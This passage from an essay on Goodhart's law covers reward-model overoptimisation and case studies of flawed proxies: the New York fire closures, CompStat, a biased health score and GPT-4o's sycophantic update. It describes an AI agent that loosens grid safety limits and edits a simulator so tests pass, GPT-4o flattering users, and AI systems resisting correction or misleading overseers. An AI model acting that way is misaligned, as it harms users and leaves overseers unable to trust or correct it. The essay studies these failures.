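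For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows so slowly that the decline can take an enormous number of samples. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, answers are best when n is about 150, and the gain disappears only at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula with α and β using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted results well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

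Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell. More training data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. The larger language model gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. This is slight evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy sooner, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

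"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the initial gap between proxy and true score mainly to regressional failure, and the eventual decline in true score mainly to extremal failure. It considers adversarial failure unlikely in its experiment because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but warns that the curves might stop holding once models can. The "true" score also came from a model, so the experiment left out any difference between the answers people choose in comparisons and what they really want.

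*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern for newer methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model. It approximates the true score by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a simple quadratic. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. Models with less capacity relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

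In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, rubrics with a weak judge produced the same rise and fall. The model trained with a strong judge was still improving on an outside benchmark at its last checkpoint. A better proxy can therefore delay the peak considerably, but these experiments cannot show whether the peak would eventually disappear.

### When a proxy survives

A proxy without errors stays reliable under any amount of optimisation. If the proxy has errors, the result of strong optimisation depends largely on how often they are extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases, so very large errors are not very rare.

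If the error is independent of true value and its tail is light enough, selecting ever higher scores keeps raising true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value eventually falls back to what it would have been without selection.

Suppose two graders score answers whose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One grader makes normally distributed errors of the same size on every answer type. The other is perfect except for one answer in 10,000, to which it adds a bonus of anything from hundreds to many thousands of points. The developer keeps the top-scoring answer:

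| Answers to choose from | Average true quality, normal errors | Average true quality, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | about 0 |

Among 100 answers there is usually no huge error, and the second grader does better. Among a million answers there are about 100 huge errors, and the answer with the largest bonus wins. A developer who tested the graders on a small sample would choose the wrong grader.

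Developers often try to prevent this by penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty, when based on KL divergence, can fail if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can act like the original almost all the time and rarely give an answer with an extremely high score. An answer that scores a million points raises the average by 10 if it appears once in 100,000 times. The penalty is then tiny and the average reward is high, but the model is no more useful than before.

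Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, testing each on 30,000 random strings of text and one also on 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the results looked light-tailed, although those for one model on random text were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text did not find rewards large enough to cause the failure. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, while causing a large KL divergence. This is reassuring about those two models, but they expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails.

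They also say that errors and true value are probably not independent in practice. The medical rubrics had this problem. Their reward was capped at 1, which rules out rare enormous scores, but the longer answers that raised it also contained more false claims.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more, the goal still keeps rising with the proxy. But the correlation between the goal and the proxy falls to zero among the highest proxy scores, so a developer who saw only that correlation could stop optimising too early.

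They also studied a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when the goal is low. Strong optimisation then drives the goal to its minimum instead of back to its average, and lighter tails make it fall faster. The expected goal is roughly proportional to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the minimum acceptable score and a higher b means a lighter tail. Doubling m cuts the expected goal to about a quarter if b = 3 and to about a sixteenth if b = 5. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* had found, assuming independence, that errors with thicker tails than the goal were the dangerous ones. Judging a proxy therefore depends on whether the optimiser can produce large errors by damaging the goal, as well as on how thick the tails are.

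### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and not the actions that lead to them, would need an impractically large amount of detail to avoid these problems.

They compare a robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective. The untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless, while the superintelligent one does everything it can to rearrange the world, probably with terrible results. They count an outcome as catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold somewhere between the values of these two outcomes.

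To avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer values. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The bound divides by p because an acceptable outcome may be impossible in the actual environment, so the objective has to identify many alternatives.

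Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. Its objective is based on the number of power cuts and whether the software passes simulation tests. Most cuts happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. The score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer can forbid this once someone thinks of it, but there are too many possible failures to forbid in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions.

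The size of the bound depends heavily on these guesses. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a corresponding figure of 0.001 for an unrelated objective, and p at one in a billion, D is about 4 bits and the minimum is half a gigabyte, which is small by the standards of modern training data. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are far rarer than this.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People and neural networks routinely generalise. Someone who dislikes one blackout, for example, probably dislikes a similar one an hour later. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes and argue that generalisation would not help much, but they assume that the outcomes in each group are equally attainable. Their result is therefore stronger evidence about objectives that designers specify case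 by case than about objectives that a model learns well.

They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, some objective combined with weak enough optimisation does better than leaving things alone, however little information the designer can provide. The proof does not help the designer find that combination.

### Maier and colleagues' principled limit

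Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. They argue that developers cannot write down everything they want, and that training never fully achieves the objective they do write down. Without a full specification of the true goal, developers cannot measure how the errors are distributed or calculate in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. Maier and colleagues think that optimising highly capable agents past that point would lead to an irreversible loss of control, because systems that resist correction would score better. They propose stopping training early, with a safety margin, or limiting models' capacity.

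The idea of limiting optimisation has a longer history. Marklund and colleagues list several papers that discuss it, including *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* by Karwowski and colleagues (2023). *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes that paper as measuring how far a particular machine learning system suffers from Goodhart's law. Maier and colleagues go further and propose a limit for general-purpose AI as a whole.

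The weakest step in Maier and colleagues' argument is treating harmful over-optimisation as the plausible default when the distribution of errors is unknown. They reason that light tails are unlikely because errors can grow in any of the many directions the objective leaves open. That could be right, but Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in the reward models they tested, and Majka and El-Mhamdi's results show that tails alone don't determine the outcome. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only specific distributions.

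Researchers can sometimes find the turning point. Gao and colleagues could predict peak scores for reward models of different sizes, but only because they had a gold-standard model to check against. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign close to the peak without using their panel. Neither method would reveal a value that the gold standard or the rubric also left out.

If the turning point really is unknowable, it is hard to see how anyone could set the limit, because a safety margin has to be measured from a known point. Developers also lack a common unit for measuring that distance, since Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves a model much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. Maier and colleagues give no figure for the limit. Their argument is stronger as a case for caution. If a mistake would be irreversible, even a rough limit could be worth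 having, but developers would have to set it by weighing risks and benefits, because the theorems do not say where it should be.

### Is value fragile?

These arguments stem from an older dispute about how closely an objective must match the true goal. Yudkowsky claimed that value is fragile, and that a future not shaped by detailed human values "will contain almost nothing of worth". In his examples, an optimiser with every human value except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever, and one that leaves out consciousness might produce a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

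The AI researcher Katja Grace objected that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific kinds of small difference. Each example removes one part of human values completely, which is different from getting every part slightly wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses her objection in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*.

The hospital ward shows how much this matters. Suppose the hospital includes conversation in the objective but gives it too little weight, so that the program maximises √x + w√y, or ln x + w ln y in the logarithmic case. With 100 hours to divide, the true values are:

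| Weight w on conversation | True value with roots | True value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 14.14 | 7.82 |
| 0.5 | 13.42 | 7.71 |
| 0.1 | 10.95 | 6.72 |
| 0 (omitted) | 10.00 | no lower limit |

Halving the weight does very little harm. Even at a tenth of the correct weight, the ward does better than at the start in both cases, however hard the program optimises. With logarithms, only complete omission is ruinous. Diminishing returns make omission dangerous in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, but here they protect an underweighted value, because the last few hours of conversation are worth so much. Where returns do not diminish, a small numerical error can matter far more, as it did with the vinegar in Dantzig's diet.

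Carlsmith describes the best formal argument for fragility as a version of extremal failure. Two measures of value may agree on familiar cases, but extreme optimisation searches a much larger space, where they may be unrelated. If they are, the option that scores highest on one measure is on average no better by the other than a random option, and a random arrangement of matter is probably worthless. He adds that the argument is incomplete because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two measures stop agreeing.

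The theorems answer part of that question. Ruin follows if the objective completely omits something vital that competes with the rest for resources, or if extreme errors outweigh differences in true value. Grace's objection holds if every important value has some weight, returns diminish and the errors stay small even in unfamiliar conditions. Which of these conditions a trained AI system meets is an empirical question. A system trained on a vast amount of human writing probably gives some weight to most things people care about, but its judgements may not remain sensible in situations no one has written about. *Extinction Risks from AI* notes that the papers on Goodhart's law it reviews do not address which models would be informative about outcomes as extreme as extinction.

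Carlsmith also points out that the argument for fragility leads to implausible conclusions if people apply it without limits, because humans' values differ from one another too. Some of his friends would be happy with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people with complete control would create something far better than a nearly worthless future, which is some evidence that moderately different values need not be disastrous.

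He thinks much of the danger depends on the assumption that one agent takes over and optimises everything. People with different values live together partly because none of them can take over. This does not reassure him much, because AI might upset the balance of power, and a world with many competing AI systems could still go badly if none of them cared about people.

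## Whether earlier methods were stopped in time

The critic who asked why Christiano singled out measurability also argued, in 2019, that people try every new method too widely but soon find where it stops being useful and go no further. The trial phase, the critic said, rarely causes large-scale harm. Dantzig, for example, gave up on his computed menus after a few attempts. People mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve, and went on valuing things nobody can reduce to arithmetic, such as love, honour and justice. Someone around 1950 might have worried that an age of algorithms would make people forget these. Anyone who expects machine learning to turn out differently has to explain why. The critic thought a sudden jump to general intelligence would largely explain it, but Part I of Christiano's essay does not depend on such a jump.

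The critic also saw no particular evidence that the scenario had begun. If the problem grows gradually, signs of it should appear well before AI matches human abilities, and by 2019 companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning.

Rohin Shah replied that history offers hardly any precedent for the scenario, in which he imagined AI being responsible for more than 90% of the economy. The historical record therefore provides little evidence for or against Christiano's argument. Shah attributed the missing evidence to AI still having a very minor economic effect. He counted the concerns about biased algorithms as an early sign, since nobody can measure how fair a classifier is.

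Another participant in the discussion thought the difference lay in what the systems do. Early algorithms gave recommendations that people could ignore, so trying them carried almost no risk. Deep reinforcement learning has to act on some environment before anyone learns much about it, and its mistakes are harder to see. The reply implies that a method that only gives advice is fairly safe. The New York fire department's use of such a method in the 1970s is a test of that claim.

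### Closing fire stations in New York

The department began working with RAND in January 1968, after fire alarms had almost doubled in five years, from 116,000 to 227,000, while the number of firefighters had barely grown. *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004) is an insider's account, as Kolesar worked on the project. The team judged the department mainly by its response time, which is how long a fire engine takes to arrive.

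The modellers knew that response time was a proxy. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, already discussed using internal measures of performance in place of global ones. Thomson (2012), in *Fire Engineering*, quotes a 1975 article in which RAND's researchers presumed that faster responses would save lives and property, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown". Arthur Swersey, another member of the team, later worked on fire stations in Connecticut. Swersey, Goldring and Geyer (1993), in *Improving Fire Department Productivity*, say that attempts to work out what a minute of response time is worth had still produced no valid general results, so studies of station locations used travel time instead.

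One of the project's main tools was a square-root law, under which the average distance an engine travels is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of available fire companies per square mile. An invented example shows how this law can affect a list of closures. Two districts have four stations each and will lose one. The travel times come from a formula that Swersey and colleagues used, which RAND had fitted to trials in four other cities.

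| | Crowded district | Outlying district |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance, four stations | 0.30 miles | 1.00 miles |
| Average distance, three stations | 0.35 miles | 1.15 miles |
| Travel time, four stations | 1 min 9 s | 2 min 21 s |
| Travel time, three stations | 1 min 14 s | 2 min 37 s |
| Serious fires a year | 100 | 10 |

A planner who wants similar response times everywhere will close the station in the crowded district, where engines still arrive more than a minute sooner than in the outlying district. But this closure would add over eight minutes of delay a year across all serious fires, while closing the outlying station would add less than three. The crowded district may have short response times because earlier officials put stations where the fires were.

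RAND's researchers tried to limit this effect by comparing areas with similar hazard ratings, and one of their later models let managers choose between a low average time citywide and equal times across regions. Even so, two critics of the closures, Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, found that the city had generally removed companies from areas with many fires.

The firehouse-siting model RAND developed in 1975, which then played a central part in the closures, also assumed that every company was free when an alarm came in. This was reasonable in New Haven, where the busiest company was out 4.5% of the time, but in New York in the late 1960s some companies had answered more than 8,000 alarms a year, nearly one an hour.

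Officials also sometimes overrode the models. According to Elmer Chapman, who ran the department's planning bureau, nobody could get away with closing a firehouse down the block from a judge's home (Flood, 2010, *Why the Bronx burned*). In such cases, officials moved down the list to a company in a poorer neighbourhood. The freedom to ignore the computer's advice, which was supposed to make early algorithms safe, therefore made the outcome worse for people without influence.

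Sources disagree even on the number of closures. According to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, an article by the modellers, the city disbanded six of its 375 companies in November 1972 and moved seven. Green and Kolesar counted 24 closed locations by 1978, with ten companies permanently eliminated. The Wallaces counted 35 companies cut between 1972 and 1975 alone.

The harm is even harder to establish. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame the cuts for an epidemic of building fires, and Flood, in *The Fires*, blames the withdrawal of fire protection for fires that displaced more than 600,000 people. But the historian Bench Ansfield attributes the fires in the Bronx mainly to landlords who burned their own buildings for insurance money. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of Ansfield's book in Metropolitics, notes that public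 housing in the same neighbourhoods hardly burned, and neither did buildings the city had taken over for unpaid taxes. That is difficult to explain if slow fire engines were the main cause. Wolfe, in *“The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, a rebuttal defending the fire chief, adds that deaths fell from 310 in 1970 to 245 in 1975, while the force shrank from 14,325 to about 11,500.

The closures probably made some fires worse without causing most of them. Nobody knows how many they made worse, partly because research on the proxy came so late. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), which compared damage with distance travelled in 115,000 fires from 1968 to 1970, appeared five years after the first closures.

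People objected immediately. The firefighters' union and residents sued, but Green and Kolesar say the strong analysis behind the closures helped to defeat the lawsuits. The Gotham Center's *All of That is What Feminism is to Me* describes how more than 200 residents occupied a Brooklyn firehouse in November 1975 to save its company, Engine 212. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, they won it back after 16 months, but only as a limited unit that served the immediate area, and they had to occupy the building again in 1991 to get a full engine company. When the Wallaces attacked the models in a scholarly journal in 1980, RAND's modellers replied in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the Wallaces had been making the same allegations for more than three years.

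Thomson found the city using much the same approach decades later. It closed six fire companies in 2003 and proposed to close 20 more in 2011, partly based on average response times. Of these 26 companies, 21 were in or next to the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

New Haven used the same siting model with more success. In 1991 the model showed that the city could close one engine company at small risk and save about $750,000 a year. The study had left out the medical units, which answered about 16,000 calls a year, compared with fewer than 5,000 fire alarms. After the fire chief made a counterproposal involving those units, Swersey and his colleagues admitted that they had defined the problem too narrowly. They designed a plan in which the same crews handled both kinds of emergency, and the city adopted it within months. The chief knew what the model omitted and was helping with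 the study, while New Yorkers who knew what it omitted in their city had to go to court.

### CompStat

CompStat's faults took longer to become public, although many police officers knew about them. New York's police introduced the system in 1994. Its managers set numerical targets for reducing serious crime and hold commanders to account for the latest figures at regular meetings. The figures leave out crimes that officers discourage victims from reporting, and understate those that officers record as less serious offences.

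The main evidence comes from *The Crime Numbers Game*, a book by John Eterno, a retired police captain, and Eli Silverman, which Allinson (2012) reviews under the same title. Eterno and Silverman surveyed retired commanders in 2008. Among those who had served under CompStat, 160 knew of later changes to crime reports, and 78% of these 160 considered at least some of the changes unethical. They also compared the police figures with other records. Between 1999 and 2006, the number of assaults police reported fell by almost 50%, while emergency-room visits for assault rose by 90%. Between 2000 and 2009, burglaries fell by 41%, while criminal trespass, a lesser offence, rose by 70.7%.

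The criminologist Franklin Zimring accepts that officers downgrade some crimes, but thinks they downgrade too few to discredit the overall decline. He compared the police figures for homicide, robbery, burglary and car theft with insurance claims, health statistics and victim surveys, and they matched closely. Eterno and Silverman also believe that serious crime fell substantially. The evidence for manipulation is strong, but it doesn't support a precise figure for the gap, such as the officers' estimate that the true fall was half the reported one.

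Victims bore much of the harm. A retired detective described questioning a rape suspect and discovering six earlier attacks by the same man, most of which police had recorded as criminal trespass.

Police unions complained publicly in 2004. At about the same time, the Village Voice's *Something's Missing* reported a suspicious rise in "lost property". Officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded his supervisors and, according to Morganteen (2013), suffered retribution for trying to expose the practice. The police commissioner appointed a review panel in January 2011 and gave it three to six months, but it did not report until July 2013. DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013) says that the panel nevertheless called the department's auditing "robust". The panel recommended outside review of the audits, and the commissioner promised to follow its advice.

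By contrast, police in Washington, who had adopted parts of CompStat from 2002, shut down the independent unit that checked crime reports in 2013 and did not replace it for more than a decade, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026). The mayor requested the inspection in December 2025, after allegations of downgrading, and the police have now agreed to create a new review office. The inspectors examined the controls and did not test whether the statistics were accurate, as NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* points out.

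CompStat also bears on the claim that AI's errors are harder to see. Clarke argued that people caught the manipulation because human institutions are fairly easy to understand from outside, unlike machine learning systems. Shah answered that a machine learning system is easier to interpret than a human brain, so replacing individual employees with AI need not make an organisation more opaque, though replacing a whole institution might. Another commenter replied that it is easier to learn why an editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, because the editor can answer questions. In New York, much of the evidence came from people whose consciences led them to talk, including Schoolcraft, who used a hidden recorder.

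### A health score that predicted costs

The best answer to the objection about missing evidence was published the same year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from specially trained nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind were applied to about 200 million people a year.

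The programmes were meant for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, which are easier to measure. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients and did not use race as an input. But less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

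The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different objectives. Among the patients with the highest predicted costs, 14.1% were Black. When the model predicted active chronic illnesses instead, the share was 26.7%. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on an objective that combined health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84%.

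The objective was fairly easy to fix, but someone had to notice the problem first. The study's records began in 2013, six years before publication. Patients didn't know their scores, and a hospital that compared predicted costs with later bills would have found the predictions accurate. Predicted cost was also a good objective for an insurer planning its budget, but it failed when health systems used it to decide who needed help.

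This was a simple prediction that involved no search through clever strategies. The manufacturer cooperated once outsiders had shown the fault. The case therefore supports Christiano's claim that organisations widely deploy poor proxies, but not his claim that people will be unable to replace those proxies.

### OpenAI's four days

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

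Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its scores looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. The release was complete on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

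This is close to the pattern the 2019 critic described. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations and posted examples, and OpenAI still had the old model to restore. But people who wanted reassurance about a dangerous decision were probably among the least likely to complain. The rollback also removed only this update's effects, and nobody had established that the earlier version was free of sycophancy.

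### The case against predicting people

Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, argue that algorithms like the health score share faults that better engineering will not easily remove. By predictive optimisation they mean using machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and making decisions about them on that basis. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight particularly consequential systems, including tools that predict reoffending, child neglect and job performance. They raise seven objections:

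- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision. Knowing that a defendant will probably miss a court date does not tell a judge whether jail or a text-message reminder is the better response.
- The outcome that the system predicts differs from what the decision-makers care about.
- The training data rarely match the people on whom an organisation uses the system.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately.
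- Adjusting the algorithm does not fix unequal performance between groups.
- The people affected have little chance to contest a decision.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

Wang and colleagues found that the objections applied to all eight systems. They conclude that developers should have to show such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Choosing the most consequential systems was sensible for this purpose, but it makes the results weak evidence of how often ordinary prediction tools fail.

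Defenders of prediction compare it with the human decisions it would replace. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, studied bail decisions in New York City. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures come from simulations, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly addressed this problem by comparing lenient judges with stricter ones. Wang and colleagues' first two objections still apply, because a judge may care about more than the predicted outcome. But the repaired health score suggests that a better choice of outcome can sometimes remove much of the harm.

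Shah made a similar comparison when he questioned Clarke's example of predictive policing. Clarke agreed that a flawed algorithm could be better than the practice it replaces, but added that adopting the algorithm might entrench it, or set a precedent for systems that do more harm once they are more capable. The comparison also matters for the fire stations, because New York would have cut its budget without RAND, and officials who protected judges' neighbourhoods despite the models might have protected them even more without the models.

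### What went with quick correction

| Case | Objective | What it left out | Who noticed | Time to correction | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire stations | Response time | How much harm a delay does in each area | Residents, firefighters, the Wallaces | One station partly restored after 16 months; similar criteria in 2011 | Mostly poorer neighbourhoods |
| CompStat | Recorded serious crime | Crimes that police downgraded or did not record | Officers, reporters, academics | Nine years from union complaints to the panel's report | Crime victims |
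| Health score | Future medical cost | Needs of people who receive less care | Outside researchers | About six years to notice, then a tested repair | Black patients |
| GPT-4o | Rewards that included user ratings | Whether agreement was good for the user | Users | Four days | Users |

Well-documented failures are a biased sample, so these cases can't show how often people stop in time. When someone tries a method for a week and drops it, usually nobody writes about it, so the record makes the past look worse than it was. Harm that nobody notices also leaves no record, and the health score's harm would have gone unnoticed if researchers had not obtained both the scores and the patients' medical files. The critic claimed only that large-scale harm is rare, and four cases cannot refute that, but they are evidence against the idea that people reliably find the limits of a method's domain quickly.

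Two of the replies to the critic also look weaker. Three of the four systems mainly informed people's decisions, so leaving the final decision to people did not prevent harm. Errors could be hard to see even in systems without deep learning.

It seems to have mattered more whether the people harmed could make the decision-makers change course. Dantzig had to eat the food himself. ChatGPT's users could complain in public or leave, and OpenAI depended on them. The fire department did not depend in the same way on people in the Bronx, and those people could not show a court how many minutes of delay had caused a death. OpenAI could also reverse its decision much more easily because it had kept the old model, whereas the city had disbanded fire companies and needed the savings.

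Some AI deployments in 2026 meet these conditions better than others. A chatbot that a company runs on its own servers comes closest, because users see every answer and the developer can restore an earlier version within a day. Even so, Jones and colleagues found that users often need feedback to notice wrong answers. A hospital, employer or police force that uses AI to make decisions about other people is in much the same position as the users of the health score, because the people harmed may never see the output.

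Agents make reversal harder, because restoring an old model does not undo what the new one has done. OpenAI could retrain the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could not reverse the attack. A developer also cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them.

Shah's point about the share of the economy that AI runs matters here because an organisation that replaces employees with AI loses people who can notice a bad objective and refuse to go along with it, though he did not give this reason. In New York, firefighters sued, police officers talked to reporters and a retired detective described what his colleagues had done to the files. Developers can have other models check an AI system's reasoning for problems, but this only helps if someone in charge wants to know about them.

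## Why objectives known to be flawed stay in use

Many New York police officers knew that CompStat's figures were misleading long before the department's review panel reported. People can recognise a flawed objective and still be unable to replace it. Clarke looked for reasons why the damage in Christiano's scenario might last, and described five:

1. Short-term incentives. Each organisation gains by using a system with a flawed objective, even if all of them would be better off without it.
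2. Regulatory capture. People who profit from the system resist limits on it. In 2019, for instance, Facebook spent $17 million lobbying the US government, where regulators wanted new rules.
3. Ambiguity. People are richer and the figures look good, so reasonable people disagree about whether anything is wrong.
4. Dependency. Society can no longer function without the systems, and people stop learning the skills they would need to replace them.
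5. Opposition. The systems work against repair, either by misleading people or by resisting changes to their objectives.

Clarke is inconsistent about dependency. He first lists it with opposition as a possible cause of permanent lock-in, but later treats it as something that would only make repair slower and more costly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of human influence as permanent only if people have no realistic way of ever restoring it. By that standard, incentives, lobbying and ambiguity only cause delay, since a new law or better evidence can overcome them. Dependency could make repair prohibitively expensive. Opposition is the most likely to make repair impossible, because a capable system could respond to each new attempt.

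Even a delay can do permanent damage if something irreversible happens in the meantime.

### Two companies and one bad ranking

In Clarke's example of predictive policing, a police chief who stopped using an unfair algorithm could lose their job if reported crime rose, while other departments carried on as before.

A game between two social media companies shows how this works. Both rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely users are to click, like, share or keep watching. Both know that users would be happier with posts they say they value. The invented payoffs are annual profits in millions of dollars:

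| | B ranks by engagement | B ranks by stated preferences |
|---|---|---|
| A ranks by engagement | A 40, B 40 | A 80, B 20 |
| A ranks by stated preferences | A 20, B 80 | A 60, B 60 |

A and B each earn $20 million more by ranking for engagement, whatever the other does. Both therefore rank for engagement, although neither is mistaken about the objective, and each earns $40 million. If both changed, each would earn $60 million.

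A fine of $25 million a year for engagement ranking would solve the problem. If one company changed, the other would earn $55 million by keeping engagement ranking and $60 million by changing too. If one company kept it, the other would earn $15 million by keeping it and $20 million by changing. The companies might even manage without a fine if each promised to return to engagement ranking for good if the other cheated. Cheating would then gain a company $20 million in the first year and lose it $20 million in every later year, so it would not pay if the company valued next year's profit at least half as much as this year's. But each company would have to be able to see how the other ranks its posts, and such deals are harder to keep among many companies.

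Both companies in this game would welcome the fine because it would raise their profits. Regulatory capture becomes a problem when the harm falls on other people. If engagement ranking earned each company $70 million when both used it, a ban would cost each $10 million a year, and each could afford to spend nearly that much fighting it.

### When the figures look good

Defenders of a flawed system can usually point to rising figures, while critics may have only a vague sense that life is getting worse. In the world Clarke imagines, health statistics, reported life satisfaction and GDP would all look excellent because AI systems were optimising them.

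Suppose complaints against a city's police fall from 1,000 a year to 600 after the city starts using an AI system to reduce them. The police may be behaving better, or people may have given up complaining. Clarke suggests that even a system that plans only until the end of the day might discourage complaints by offering better protection to people who don't complain. The count would be 600 either way. To find out which explanation is right, the city needs a figure that the system isn't trying to change, like the emergency-room visits that CompStat's critics looked at. If the city adds that figure to the objective, the figure becomes less useful as a check.

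An accurate measure can also hide a failure when the damage takes a long time to appear. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells James Scott's account of German scientific forestry in *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century foresters planted timber trees at regular intervals and removed the undergrowth. Timber production and revenue rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But without varied plants and fallen leaves, the soil deteriorated and the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, which became apparent only after several generations. Foresters then had to use fertiliser and insecticide, and reintroduce birds and insects. The timber figures had been correct, but they did not measure the condition of the soil on which later harvests would depend.

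### Value capture

People may also stop seeing a measure as flawed because they have come to want a high score for its own sake. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture, and gives three conditions for it in *Value Capture* (2024). First, a person or group has rich, subtle or still-developing values. Second, their surroundings offer a simplified version of those values, often a number. Third, they let this version dominate their decisions in that part of life, without adapting it to themselves.

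Adopting a measure as one's own value is different from being judged by it. When *US News and World Report* began ranking American law schools, schools that followed their own missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. A dean who chased a higher rank to avoid these losses might have kept all her old values and been glad to see the rankings abolished. A student who took for granted that the highest-ranked school was the best one for him had adopted the ranking as his own value. Changing the incentives could free the dean from chasing rank, but it would not address the problem for the student, who would see no need for a change.

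Nguyen relies here on the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied online discussions among applicants and concluded that most seemed to care directly about rank. These discussions are imperfect evidence, since some applicants cared about rank only because employers did. A better example may be the United Nations' Human Development Index. Its creators warned that it was a gross oversimplification, but governments became intent on raising their rank even though no concrete reward depended on it.

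People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who counts steps to get fit can stop after a few months, ask whether she feels better and choose a different target if she doesn't. Nguyen thinks many people begin this way and later forget to ask. Others come to judge success by the measure but still describe their values as they always did, so a survey of their values would not reveal the change. For example, an academic may sincerely say that she wants to understand the world, but judge a paper's success by its citation count.

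Explaining what is wrong with value capture is harder. Nguyen accepts that people often choose it, for example by buying a fitness tracker to motivate themselves, and that everyone gets values from other people. He is undecided whether value capture violates autonomy. His main argument is that people do better when they adjust their values in response to experience. As a rock climber, he was miserable while he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, and much happier once he looked for elegant climbs instead. Institutions discourage this kind of adjustment because they need everyone to use the same measure.

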